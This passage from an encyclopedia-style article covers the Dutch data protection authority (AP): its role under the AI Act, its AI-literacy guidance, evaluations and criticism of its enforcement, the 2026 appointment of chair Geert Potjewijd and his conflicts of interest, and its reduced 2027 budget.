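Under the AI Act, each country designates its own supervisors, so the advice needed a Dutch law to take effect. In August 2025 the government was still preparing one, according to The Legal 500's *The Netherlands Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The cabinet took a further step on supervision by April 2026, but it is unclear which Dutch regulators held formal powers under the Act in December 2026. The coordinating role the AP has held since 2023 is not itself a formal power under the Act.

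The AP has helped organisations prepare for the AI Act's rules on AI literacy, under which staff should understand the systems they work with. Its second guide, *Verder bouwen aan AI-geletterdheid* (2025), describes AI literacy as a continuous effort that depends on each employee's role. In spring 2025, Verdier had made a similar point about businesses' need for knowledge.

### Criticism of the AP

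Dutch law requires the government to have independent public bodies evaluated for efficiency and effectiveness. Zouridis, Leenes and colleagues, from Tilburg University and the consulting firm Berenschot, evaluated the AP and completed their report, *Evaluatie Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens*, in October 2024. A steering committee used it to draw up recommendations, and the Dutch government responded to them in July 2025.

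Critics disagree about whether the AP is too strict or too lenient. In *New chair of the Netherlands' DPA*, the lawyers Meijer and Brand described Wolfsen's reading of "legitimate interest" as "ultra-strict". The EU court rejected that reading in 2024.

In April 2025 Michiel van Nispen, a Socialist member of parliament, questioned the government about a report that public bodies may profile people by risk without a specific law. The government's answers, *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* (Van Marum and Struycken, 2025), identify the source as an article by Fatma Çapkurt about the AP's advice.

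Amnesty International and the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom also hoped for more enforcement from the AP, and wrote to its new chair on 31 July 2026, the day before he took office. In their letter, *Welkomstbrief aan de nieuwe voorzitter van de Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens* (2026), they argued that organisations comply poorly with privacy law, and that the government collects enormous amounts of data and regularly experiments with profiling algorithms.

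The AP has imposed some very large fines, including €100 million on the company behind the taxi app Yango, which had stored data on Russian servers. But a few large fines do not answer the complaint that organisations seldom face any consequences.

### A new chair and a smaller budget

Geert Potjewijd succeeded Wolfsen on 1 August 2026 for a five-year term, which the government can renew once. He had worked at the law firm De Brauw since 1998, as managing partner from 2016 to 2019 and as co-head of its data protection practice for ten years, according to De Brauw's *Geert Potjewijd appointed chair of Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP)* (2026). DutchNews.nl reported that his clients included TikTok, Uber, Oracle and Salesforce. Verdier welcomed him in the AP's statement, saying that he "literally brings the outside world in" and praising his motivation to strengthen human rights and protect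 democracy.

Potjewijd's experience also creates conflicts of interest. Until May 2027 he may not take part in discussions about several big tech companies that he or De Brauw used to represent, according to Drimble's *Voorzitter Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens moet afzijdig blijven over ex-klanten* (2026).

Verdier, if she is still vice-chair, would most likely replace him in these cases, though this is not established. She would then have the casting vote in a disagreement with the third member, unless the case fell within that member's portfolio.

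The new chair also has a smaller budget. The AP will have €56.8 million in 2027, €3.1 million (about 5%) less than in 2026, according to Monterie (2026) in *Bezuiniging op AP verzwakt privacytoezicht*. In 2020, before the government gave the AP the task of coordinating the supervision of algorithms, KPMG calculated that it would need €66.3 million by 2025.
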